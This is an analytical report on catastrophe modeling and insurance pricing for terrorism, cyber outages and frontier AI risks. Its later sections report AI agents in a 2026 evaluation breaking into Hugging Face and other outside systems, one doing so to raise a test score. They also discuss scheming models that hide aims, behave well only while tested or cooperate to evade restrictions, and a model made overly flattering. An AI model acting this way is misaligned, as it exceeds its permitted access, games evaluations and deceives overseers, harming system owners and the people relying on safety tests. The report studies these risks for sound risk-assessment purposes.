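The first term is the reduction in the target's risk if attackers don't respond to its added security. The second is the further reduction because they devote fewer resources to attacking it. The second term raises the risk to other targets by exactly as much as it lowers this owner's, so it doesn't benefit the country as a whole. An accurate premium would reward the owner for both terms, but the ideal discount would cover only the first. A catastrophe model that keeps the odds of attack fixed when a building adds barriers also calculates only the first term. This error makes the model misprice individual buildings, but it would bring the discount closer to the ideal.

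In the earlier example of buildings A and B, where the insurer is unsure of the attacker's preferences, adding protection to A reduces A's expected loss by 31 but the total for both buildings by only 13. If the protection costs the equivalent of 20, an accurate discount would persuade A's owner to buy it even though the two owners together would be worse off.

This argument assumes that attackers can see the protection. Lakdawalla and Zanjani contrast guards and cameras with LoJack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it discourages them from stealing any car. Protection may also leave terrorists with less money, for example by discouraging their backers. That could offset the shift of attacks toward other targets, so the net effect on those targets is uncertain.

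Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, reached the opposite conclusion for cases in which an attack can enter through someone else's weak point. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag first checked in on another airline. In their example, each of two airlines can pay 95 to screen the bags that its own passengers check in. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of a bomb in those bags, and a 20% chance that one arrives from the other airline if the other doesn't screen either. Any explosion costs the airline 1,000, and a second bomb adds nothing to the loss. The expected cost to the first airline is then:

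| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| First airline screens | 95 | 295 |
| First airline does not screen | 100 | 280 |

Screening saves the first airline 5 if the other airline also screens, but costs it an extra 15 if the other does not. Each may therefore wait for the other, and each then bears a cost of 280 instead of the 95 it would bear if both screened.

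Ordinary insurance would not solve this problem, because each airline's insurer pays only for that airline's losses. If one airline starts screening while the other does not, its own expected loss falls by 80, so its insurer cannot offer a discount large enough to cover the cost of 95. The other airline's expected loss falls by 180. An insurer that covered both would save 260, more than enough to pay for the screening. Kunreuther and Heal note that a monopoly insurer or a public insurance program, unlike competing insurers, would have this incentive.

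The same reasoning applies when protection pushes attacks onto neighbors, because an insurer that covered both A and B would count the loss at B and offer a smaller discount. Lakdawalla and Talley found that ideal liability rules would make seemingly unlikely defendants pay equally unlikely plaintiffs, and they suggest a mutual public insurance pool for potential targets. Pool Re is closer to such a pool than any US insurer, since it reinsures many insurers under one scheme. It could in principle base the discount for a security measure on the measure's effect on total losses, but it would first need to know whether the measure stops attacks or only moves them.

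For offices, both effects may occur at once. Barriers at one tower might lead a truck bomber to attack the tower next door, and the blast would still damage the first. An insurer would be wrong to treat the first tower's risk as gone, and the first tower's owner would have reason to want the neighboring tower protected too.

### How free federal cover weakens the reward

TRIA leaves insurers with less to gain from a customer's security, because they pay, and charge for, only part of a large loss. Take the insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums, which pays $300 million of a $700 million loss, and suppose the whole loss comes from one tower and its contents. The tower has a 1 in 500 chance of such an attack each year. Its owner could buy guards who halve that chance or strengthen the structure so that the same attack costs $500 million:

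| | Reduction in total expected loss per year | Reduction in insurer's expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Guards halve the chance of attack | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Stronger structure limits the loss to $500 million | $400,000 | $80,000 |

For the guards, the insurer could still halve the part of the premium that covers expected claims, but that part is smaller, so the discount is worth less. The stronger structure would earn a smaller discount in percentage terms too, because it cuts the total loss by 29% but the insurer's share by only 13%. Most of the savings go to the government. After an attack, the federal surcharge would be a percentage of each policyholder's premium, so an owner who had protected the building well would still pay it.

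Lakdawalla and Zanjani think some weakening of the incentive to buy protection is desirable. If the government pays half of an owner's premium, a measure that lowers the premium by $100 saves the owner only $50, so the owner buys less protection. They argue that this limits the harm that protection does to neighbors, and that some subsidy is therefore always worthwhile in their model. Where one owner's protection helps others, as with the airlines, the subsidy makes things worse. The argument also doesn't explain well why Congress created the program, which was meant to keep cover available while the industry recovered.

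Pool Re pays the British government for its backstop, but such a charge rewards security only if it varies with each building's protection. Several insurers and industry associations told GAO that no reliable model existed for pricing terrorism by risk.

### What pricing by location could still do

Price differences between locations may have influenced decisions even if nobody got a discount for hiring guards. Insurers can check an address much more easily than a security plan, and location matters more to the expected loss. RMS estimated an 89% chance that any attack would be in one of ten cities, and ISO's loss cost was 30 times higher in lower Manhattan than in upstate New York. Few security measures could plausibly reduce a building's risk by that much. Lakdawalla and Zanjani count moving out of downtown and avoiding prominent towers as self-protection, so pricing by location rewards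 some kinds of security.

Terrorism premiums gave companies little reward for moving somewhere safer. At ISO's 2003 loss costs, moving $100 million of property from lower Manhattan to upstate New York would have saved $29,000 a year, less than 0.5% of the rent for a company paying $6 million a year. Hardly any company would move for that, but staying could still have been a sensible response to the price. If the loss costs were about right, the expected property damage was too small to justify leaving, and a company that had feared a much larger risk could have learned this from its premium.

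However, the price left out the federal share of the loss, and the workers' compensation charge was usually the same throughout a state. A company comparing Manhattan with upstate New York would have seen different prices for insuring its building but the same charge for covering its employees.

Insurers used location more actively, mostly to limit how much they would cover. One told GAO that it estimated its possible loss from a building collapse at each of more than 200 landmarks and set a limit for each. GAO had found earlier that insurers cared first about limiting their exposure and second about price. These limits affected who could buy cover and from whom, but they did not depend on attack probabilities.

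Stronger evidence would come from places where the price changed sharply but the threat did not. In 2003 the agreed loss cost for commercial buildings in Manhattan was 3 cents per $100 south of 59th Street and 1.8 cents north of it, a difference of $12,000 a year for a $100 million building. If owners responded to price, those just south of the line should have bought less terrorism cover after 2003, or spent more on safety, than similar owners just north of it. Researchers would need the premiums owners actually paid, since insurers did not have to use ISO's loss costs.

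A researcher could run a similar test of security discounts by comparing businesses just above and just below Pool Re's £50 million threshold. When the discount rose from 7.5% to 10%, only those above the threshold gained a slightly stronger reason to improve their security. Inspectors would have to measure the improvement, because businesses seeking a discount have a reason to overstate their security. To find out whether insurers reward security at all, a researcher could ask several of them to quote for the same building twice, with and without guards and barriers.

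## Events and probabilities for a frontier AI model

A catastrophe model for frontier AI would begin with an event catalogue and an annual rate for each event, as the hurricane and terrorism models do. Clark filled her catalogue by simulating storms from weather records, and RMS combined lists of cities, targets and weapons. Nobody has comparable records or agreed lists for frontier AI, so modelers would have to decide which events are possible before estimating their rates.

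### Writing the catalogue

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding written scenarios to the catalogue of events. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who works only from past losses covers only the first group, and each written scenario adds an event that someone can estimate.

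Each scenario is a chain of steps with its own actors, actions and setting. In one example, a terrorist makes a nerve agent using an AI model that designs molecules, then leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. A scenario is more useful if it includes a step where a different choice would have prevented the loss, because that step also suggests a safeguard.

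The paper's mathematics separates gradual losses from sudden ones. For one category of risk, the running total at time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = α*t* + σ*w*(*t*) − (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ).

The first two terms are a steady trend and small random movements around it. The terms in brackets are the losses from the *n* catastrophes that have occurred by time *t*, and the scenarios are used to estimate these losses. Catastrophes occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, however long it has been since the last one. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected loss from catastrophes is λξ a year, which is the average annual loss of an ordinary catastrophe model. The full estimate adds up λξ for observed and imagined catastrophes but leaves out unimagined ones.

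Carpenter and colleagues compare this estimate with that of an analyst who writes no scenarios but still notices an imagined risk with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ. A type of catastrophe with a rate of 1 in 100 a year and an average loss of $20 billion has an expected loss of $200 million a year. With a 25% chance of noticing it, the analyst counts $50 million on average and misses $150 million.

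This comparison assumes that the scenario-based estimate is correct. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the true expected loss would be $20 million, and the estimate from the analyst who wrote no scenarios would be closer. The increase in an estimate from including more events can be calculated, but the calculation cannot establish that the rates for those events are right.

Detailed scenarios are also hard to include in a catalogue of rates. The chance of exactly this nerve-agent attack, on these subway lines on a February morning, is close to zero, but an insurer needs the rate of all attacks that would cause a similar loss. If underwriters estimate the rate of the literal scenario, the catalogue will understate the risk. If they estimate the rate of everything like it, two similar scenarios will count some of the same attacks twice. Hurricane modelers avoid this by dividing a known total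 rate among thousands of simulated storms, but AI modelers have no known total.

### Keeping writers and underwriters apart

*Dark Speculation* proposes that a public or private agency write a scenario and send it to a group of underwriters, who would estimate its probability and the loss it would cause. The agency would then combine their answers with estimates for events that have occurred, publish the scenario and the revised figures, and start again. It should stop when another scenario would cost more to write and evaluate than it would be worth in better estimates and suggested safeguards.

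The main reason for the separation is that a frightening story can seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can treat it skeptically and give it a very low probability.

The effect can be large when there are few scenarios. Suppose five scenarios for one category of risk have expected losses that average $100 million a year, and a sixth describes a $1 trillion catastrophe. If its writers put the probability at 1 in 1,000 a year, its expected loss is $1 billion and the average rises to $250 million. If underwriters put it at 1 in 100,000, its expected loss is $10 million and the average falls to $85 million. The paper averages scenarios when it analyzes exaggeration. Averaging makes sense if each scenario is another estimate of the same risk, but if the six are separate events, a catastrophe model would add their expected losses.

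The benefit of separating scenario writers from underwriters depends on the underwriters correcting their estimates more strongly as the stories become more extreme. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are as anxious as the writers, in which case writing scenarios can make the estimate worse. Separation also leaves the writers in control of which scenarios the underwriters see. When RMS asked scientists to weight a set of climate models in 2008, its choice of models largely determined the answer.

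Underwriters would also have to estimate how likely the events are. Insurers answering the Treasury's data call, which the paper takes as its model, estimate only the loss. They told GAO that they trusted terrorism models' severity estimates far more than their frequency estimates, so the proposal would have underwriters make the kind of estimate that insurers trusted less.

Publishing the results is also risky, because terrorists could learn from the scenarios and an AI system with harmful aims might use them to choose actions that nobody had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private. That would make the estimates harder for insurers and regulators to check, as trade secrets did with hurricane models.

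### An AI version of the Treasury data call

In August 2026, Carpenter and a partly different group of colleagues proposed that the US government set up a yearly exercise for AI catastrophes based on the terrorism data call. The existing terrorism program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that the Federal Insurance Office prompt or commission AI scenarios as part of the terrorism program. It has more than 30 authors, including employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, though not every author endorses every claim.

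Insurers could do this without the government. Lloyd's of London has run disaster scenarios for decades, and 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023. Carpenter and colleagues argue, however, that the government can compel insurers to take part, and cite an estimate of more than 700 participants in the 2017 data call. The real difference in participation is probably smaller than the difference between these numbers, because smaller domestic insurers do not have to estimate the scenario's loss. Compulsion would still help, since the insurers with the most to hide about their exposure are the least likely to volunteer.

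A harder objection concerns scale. The Treasury's scenarios take place in one city or at one cloud provider, whereas an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others. Carpenter and colleagues give three answers:

- The damage from an AI-assisted bioweapon or cyberattack would resemble damage that insurers already estimate for other causes, so they could reuse that work.
- Nobody can know whether the exercise is feasible without trying it. In late 2001 terrorism insurance seemed a lost cause, and the United States now has a working market.
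- Any policy for frontier AI will have to grow with the technology, so this difficulty is not special to the data call.

The point about reusing existing work is the most persuasive, at least for harms that AI makes more likely without changing their form. The terrorism market is weaker evidence, because the law requires insurers to offer that cover and the federal government reinsures them for free. The last answer amounts to admitting the problem without solving it. A pilot would still be cheap, and even finding that insurers can't answer would be useful.

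Critics also worry that an official catastrophe exercise would spread alarm and hold back useful technology. Carpenter and colleagues expect the opposite, because underwriters would play down the least plausible scenarios. But underwriters can do that only if someone asks them for a probability. An exercise that copied the Treasury's form would produce a large loss figure without indicating how unlikely the loss was, which could easily add to the alarm. Also asking for a probability would fix this, though the answers would need supporting evidence.

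### From capability tests to a yearly probability

AI developers test whether their models can help with dangerous tasks, such as planning a biological attack. Researchers have begun to build risk models that link the results to the probability of harm, which the tests don't measure.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that an individual or very small group would cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti works at GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. His model multiplies six quantities:

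- how many people have each level of scientific training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- how likely they are to be stopped by practical obstacles or the police
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many people an epidemic would kill

He based the values on past cases, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with biologists. He then changed some of them to represent an AI system that passes two tests. In the first, a controlled trial, the system enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, it helps users write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory.

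| | Without such AI | With AI that passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Chance per year, median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

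These figures assume that nobody adds further safeguards. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the probability rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people lack a doctorate in biology, and Righetti thinks those without one are less likely to try.

The upper end of his range with AI is about 85 times the lower end. This is only somewhat narrower than the range for an attack rate estimated from one event in thirty years, where the ratio is about 220. The reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, mostly agreed with him. But they were responding to his report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be.

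Experience can do little to narrow the range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that little data exists on harm linked directly to AI, and that for biological weapons the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the rate. But thirty years without such an epidemic would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 10% a year. The capability tests may also be poor. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that inadequate benchmarks can create a false sense of security, in which case the catastrophe model would start from too low an estimate of what AI can do.

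### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks offer more evidence, because criminals carry out thousands of them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine of the 20 authors worked on it at SaferAI, a research organization. In each model,

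expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its chance of success is itself the product of the chances of each step. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into a network, a 40% chance of then gaining control of it, and a 50% chance of then encrypting the data, the overall chance is 10%. AI can raise any of these chances, and modest increases compound. If it raised each of the four main factors in expected harm by 30%, expected harm would be almost 2.9 times as high (1.3⁴).

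The team estimated each factor without AI, then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from two sets of 40 cybersecurity problems, Cybench and BountyBench. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine of the 43 experts invited gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. The team asked each expert up to 50 questions, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's own account, reports that this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

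For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together made the differences much larger, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

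With the best AI of late 2025, modeled expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. The simulated experts said AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which artificially lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and SaferAI had not yet compared the models with real incidents when it published its account.

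An insurer would find other gaps. The models produce an average annual loss for each type of attack but not the chance of one enormous loss, and Murray and colleagues say experts cannot easily allow for extreme events when they estimate an average. The models also treat defenses as fixed while attackers improve. The models' most useful output may be the ratio of losses with AI to losses without it. Cyber insurers have claims data for ordinary ransomware, so they could multiply those claims by the ratio rather than rely on the models for the whole estimate.

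A critic commenting on SaferAI's account doubted that the long chain of questions was worthwhile. He suggested describing the AI system to the experts and asking them to estimate the yearly damage directly. Experts could then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as criminals rushing into a profitable type of attack or companies improving their defenses after heavy losses. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a chain shows where the risk comes from and where people disagree. It also conceded that errors may enter when the model combines the answers, and said it would like to try both methods and compare them. If the two totals differed by a factor of ten, an insurer would know not to base a price on either.

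### The break-ins of 2026 as near misses

Incident records could supply evidence that expert panels lack. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by acting on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was running them in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The break-in was one of several cases that year in which agents got into outside systems.

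An insurer could treat such cases as near misses, as RMS treated failed terrorist plots. Suppose there are six serious cases a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a billion-dollar loss. The chance of at least one such loss is then about 6% a year, or once in 17 years, and the expected loss is about $60 million a year. If each case has only a 0.1% chance, the annual chance falls to about 0.6%, or once in 167 years, and the expected loss falls to about $6 million a year.

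The yearly rate of cases is easier to estimate than the chance that a case becomes a disaster. Six random cases in a year give a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 13 for the true yearly rate. There is no comparable range for the chance of disaster, and experts who had studied the same six cases could easily differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of it. Terrorism modelers had the same difficulty estimating the share of successful attacks that would cause a major loss.

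The number of incidents depends on how they are counted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could count as one incident or several, though an insurer should probably treat them as one because they had a common cause. If break-ins occur during tests, a developer that runs twice as many tests may have twice as many break-ins without posing more danger to its customers. Police stings similarly distorted the count of terrorist plots. RMS could rely on courts to decide which plots were real, whereas AI incidents often become public only if the developer discloses them. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a database shared by insurers, which would reduce the reliance on voluntary disclosure.

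Unlike terrorism modelers, AI modelers can rerun a near miss. They could put copies of the same agents in an isolated copy of the network, change one detail, such as how quickly someone notices the intrusion, and record how often the agents reach something valuable. In 1,000 runs, a 1% chance of a serious outcome would produce about ten, and a 0.1% chance about one. The developer would have to provide the model and the incident records, and the agents would have to behave as they did the first time. Analysts would still need to estimate what the damage would have cost.

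### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

How much of a terrorism model carries over depends on who or what causes the harm.

Most of the approach used in terrorism models carries over when a person misuses AI to attack someone, because the attacker has aims, compares options and responds to defenses. The attacker can also choose among AI models, which creates a new kind of target substitution. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 90% of the people who try to use its model for cyberattacks, and most of them switch to a competitor's model. The developer's liability insurer benefits greatly, but the total number of attacks hardly changes. Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out of their risk models because determined attackers can currently get around them. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gains access. Setting that factor separately for each AI model would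 ignore attackers who switch models, repeating the mistake of keeping the odds of attack fixed after a building adds barriers.

In an accident, such as an agent deleting a company's records because it misread an instruction, no adversary is looking for the least protected company. Fixed probabilities therefore suit accidents, as they suit failures of pumps and valves in a nuclear reactor, and modelers can measure them by testing. But measuring rare errors takes a very large number of tests. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3 in 10,000, so a company that gives it a million tasks a year could still have 300 serious errors. Testing can set a useful limit on the rate of common errors, but modelers can learn little from it about the rare ones that cause catastrophes, particularly if the tests are easier than the real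 work.

Neither approach fits loss of control, in which an AI model acts against its developer's intentions. Such a model might respond to safeguards as a terrorist would, so a fixed failure rate could be misleading. But terrorism experts could study Al Qaeda's statements and past attacks, and its aims changed slowly. An AI model's aims may be unclear even to its developer and may change with the next version. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only while the test lasts, and 10,000 good results would then be much weaker evidence of safety than they are for accidents.

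*Dark Speculation* suggests that harmful acts by a scheming model may be treated as random events with a constant average rate, because such a model would avoid acting predictably. Major's attacker similarly chooses targets at random. The paper's argument concerns the timing of harmful acts and provides no way to estimate their rate.

Researchers are still looking for a method for assessing loss of control, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) calls one of the hardest AI risks to analyze concretely. The paper applies three methods from safety engineering to one scenario, an AI coding agent working inside the company that developed it, and identifies hazards that current frameworks do not address. Those hazards could help fill an event catalogue. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) develops a score meant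 to predict failures. It tests the score in contained simulations because researchers cannot safely observe a real loss of control. The simulations cover four kinds of behavior, including hidden aims and cooperation between AI systems to get around restrictions. Even a score that ranks models correctly would not give an annual rate of failures, though it might support price differences between developers. SaferAI, which has quantified the risk of cyberattacks, says it is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

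The categories can also overlap. Suppose an agent breaks into an outside system only to get a better score on a test. It acts against its developer's wishes but without meaning to cause damage, so an insurer could reasonably classify this as an accident or as a loss of control. The choice would affect whether the insurer expected better barriers to prevent the next case or only to change how agents got in.

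### Rates that go out of date

Clark assumed that hurricane statistics stay constant, and the dispute over RMS's near-term rates concerned a rise of about 40% in the rate of major storms. AI systems change much faster than hurricane risk. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, and conclude that models based on past claims will always lag behind.

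*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and in November 2026 published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (findings summarized in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

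Suppose the number of serious incidents doubles with each year of AI progress at the current pace, and the past three years had two, four and eight. An insurer that averages those years expects 4.7 incidents next year. If progress continues at the current pace, there will be 16. If the pace doubles, next year will bring two years' worth of progress and 32 incidents, nearly seven times the insurer's estimate. Even an insurer that projected the past trend forward would expect only 16, half the actual number.

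METR measured capability, however, and did not show that incidents rise with it. Safeguards and defenses may also improve, and a more capable model may make fewer careless errors. An insurer doesn't know how these effects balance, and last year's incidents came from models its customers may no longer use.

SaferAI's method partly addresses this problem by tying each estimate to test performance instead of a date. When a new model appears, the modeler can look up its score and read off the estimated risk. But the experts' uncertainty grew as they considered more capable systems, so the estimates are least reliable for the next generation of models. New models can also exceed what the tests measure. The study used the state of the art as of October 2025, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and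 browser. SaferAI's critic doubted that the model's test scores revealed much about its likely effects, and SaferAI agreed that relying on two sets of tests was probably the main weakness of its approach.

Insurers could shorten their policies or reserve the right to change the price when a customer adopts a new model. RMS updated its attack probabilities twice a year, and an AI modeler might have to do so with every major release. Frequent updates help only if someone can tell promptly what a new model changes, and well-informed people can disagree about that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR had access to private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the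 evidence that METR had found most informative about the company's pace, on the grounds that it could help competitors. An insurer would have to set its rates without that evidence.

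## The size of AI losses and failures shared by many policyholders

Engineers understand how a blast spreads through a city, but they have no comparable knowledge of how a fault in an AI model would spread through the businesses that rely on it. The closest tools are cyber catastrophe models, which insurers use to estimate what a cloud failure or fast-spreading malware would cost them.

### How a cyber catastrophe model works

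A terrorism model needs the address of each insured building, while a cyber model needs a list of the technology each policyholder depends on, such as its cloud provider, operating system and security software. The modeler picks a failure, works out which policyholders it would affect and for how long, and applies the terms of their policies.

Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, set out the calculation for an outage. If provider *j* fails and all its users go down at once, the insurer's loss is

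Σ *w*ᵢⱼ × *τ*ᵢ × *L*ᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all policyholders *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of a policyholder's cloud-dependent business that relies on that provider, *τ*ᵢ is its yearly revenue, and *L*ᵢⱼ is the insured loss per dollar of revenue. *L*ᵢⱼ depends on how long the outage lasts, how soon a backup starts working and how long recovery takes.

Suppose a customer would lose $200,000 of insured income a day if all its cloud services stopped, and 60% of those services run on the provider that fails. The outage lasts three days, and a backup halves the daily loss after the first day. Once service returns, the remaining daily loss falls steadily to zero over the next two days. The customer loses 1 + (2 × 0.5) + 0.5 = 2.5 days of income on the affected services, or $300,000. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would lose $300 million.

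Lopez and Nkameni designed their method to help insurers balance their customers among providers, not to set prices. If the 1,000 customers were split evenly among five providers, the same outage at any one provider would cost $100 million. If every provider were equally likely to fail, the expected loss would stay the same, because the smaller losses would happen more often. But the insurer would need much less capital to survive any one outage.

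For malware, the modeler must also estimate how many computers are vulnerable and how fast the infection spreads. The 2017 NotPetya attack began in Ukraine and reached Europe, Asia and the Americas, as the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) noted in comments to the Treasury.

Most of the modeled loss is lost income. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) describes an early study in which the modeling firm CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter applied 23 scenarios to a hypothetical portfolio. Business interruption made up 92% of the insured cost of a long outage at a major cloud provider. CyberCube's *Five Lessons from the CrowdStrike Outage* gives the basic method: multiply a company's hourly revenue by the hours of downtime and by its profit margin. Some of that income is only delayed, as when a shopper returns the next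 day, and insurers have had few large claims from which to learn how much.

### How far the models disagree

Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) ran the same 50,000 policies through models from CyberCube, Guidewire and Moody's RMS. It measured disagreement on each policy by dividing the standard deviation of the three estimates by their average. When it grouped the policies by industry, this ratio generally fell between 0.75 and 1.15. Estimates of $1,000, $3,000 and $11,000 for the same policy would give a ratio in that range.

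Such disagreement weakens the case for charging customers different prices. Vendors disagreed most about small companies, because little data exists on their technology and each vendor fills the gaps with its own assumptions.

Cyber models also disagree about the size of losses. Guy Carpenter found that their estimates of the 1-in-50-year industry-wide loss varied fivefold, from a low of $5 billion (Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high*, 2023). By comparison, the choice of model could double an insurer's estimated losses from Florida hurricanes. The highest estimate of the 1-in-200-year cyber loss was $33.4 billion (ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B*).

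Further work on cyber models has not clearly brought their estimates closer together. RMS (2019) reported that the first public comparison of cyber models had found no consensus on extreme events. Five years later, Guy Carpenter found that the modeled losses were "not necessarily converging." Guidewire had removed some of the most severe events from its catalogue to keep the extremes plausible, while CyberCube had raised its estimates of the largest losses. No cyber catastrophe of that size had occurred, so the vendors could not check their estimates against actual losses.

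### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines delayed or canceled more than 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 90 minutes, and 90% of the affected systems were working again within a day.

Erica Davis of Guy Carpenter said "it was and it wasn't" when asked whether vendors had an event like the CrowdStrike outage in their catalogues, according to Insurance Business' *Guy Carpenter on the billion-dollar question posed by CrowdStrike*. Some vendors had modeled only attacks, while others had included accidents of a somewhat different kind. Most had also treated cloud outages and failures of companies' own computers as separate risks, but the CrowdStrike update caused both.

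Modelers therefore had to improvise. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) describes how analysts chose similar events from the vendors' catalogues, then changed the length of the outage and the number of affected machines. They also removed costs that only an attack would cause, such as extortion payments. Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) reports a separate estimate by the insurer Parametrix for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

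| Firm | Estimated loss | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Insured losses |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Insured losses of Fortune 500 companies |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Insured losses under standalone cyber policies |
| Guidewire | $1 billion to $3 billion | Economic losses, insured or not |

Fortune (2024) put the total loss for Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion, and on Parametrix's figures insurance covered only 10% to 20% of it. Many companies recovered within their policies' waiting periods, which are typically 4 to 12 hours, and some had no cover for accidental failures.

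A year later, people in the industry told Insurance Insider US that the outage's financial effect on insurers had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*). This supports the modelers' view that the outage would not threaten insurers, but it doesn't show which estimate was closest. Like Hurricane Andrew, the outage tested modelers' loss calculations but not their annual rates.

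CyberCube estimated that a loss of this size should occur once every two to six years, but also said it could be the largest in 20 years of cyber insurance. Both can be true because the market used to be much smaller, so the same failure would have cost insurers less. For the same reason, the quiet years before 2024 are weak evidence of how often to expect such a loss.

The outage was also a problem for insurers that reward good security. CyberCube noted that the companies hit directly were generally those that installed updates automatically, which normally protects them. It suggested that insurers might need to charge a customer with fewer ordinary losses more for catastrophes. Insurers could face the same problem with AI if the safest customers all adopt the same recommended model and safeguards.

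In October 2025 an Amazon Web Services outage lasting up to 12 hours affected more than 70,000 organizations. CyberCube estimated the insured loss at between $38 million and $581 million, Actuarial Review reported. The range is wide partly because waiting periods are often eight hours or more, so a few more hours of downtime could decide whether a company had a claim.

### Counting dependence on shared AI models

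A cyber model's list of who depends on whom is the part that applies best to AI. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so at least one of them must account for more than a quarter. An insurer can limit how many customers it has on one block in Manhattan, but it would struggle to find enough customers who use different AI models.

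An insurer can measure this accumulation without knowing how likely a failure is, much as it can add up its coverage within a given distance of a landmark. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, each with a policy that pays up to $5 million, and 300 of them use the same model. A fault in that model could cost it at most $1.5 billion under those policies. If the insurer can bear only $1 billion, it can lower the limits or turn some customers away.

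A realistic loss could be far smaller. If the fault led 10% of the 300 customers to claim an average of $1 million each, the insurer would pay $30 million, a fiftieth of the maximum. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there is no loss history for estimating how strongly AI catastrophes would affect many users at once. It proposes using events such as cloud outages and failed software updates instead. These are a reasonable guide to losses when an AI service stops working, but a less reliable one when it keeps running and makes errors.

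A company notices an outage at once and can switch to a backup. Trout and colleagues say most developers of AI applications keep one ready with another model provider. A backup doesn't help if an AI agent appears to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. In the cloud calculation, the delay before a backup starts would also have to include the time it takes to notice the fault, which could be weeks. In 2025 OpenAI took a week to reverse an update that had made one of its models excessively flattering, a fault many users could see.

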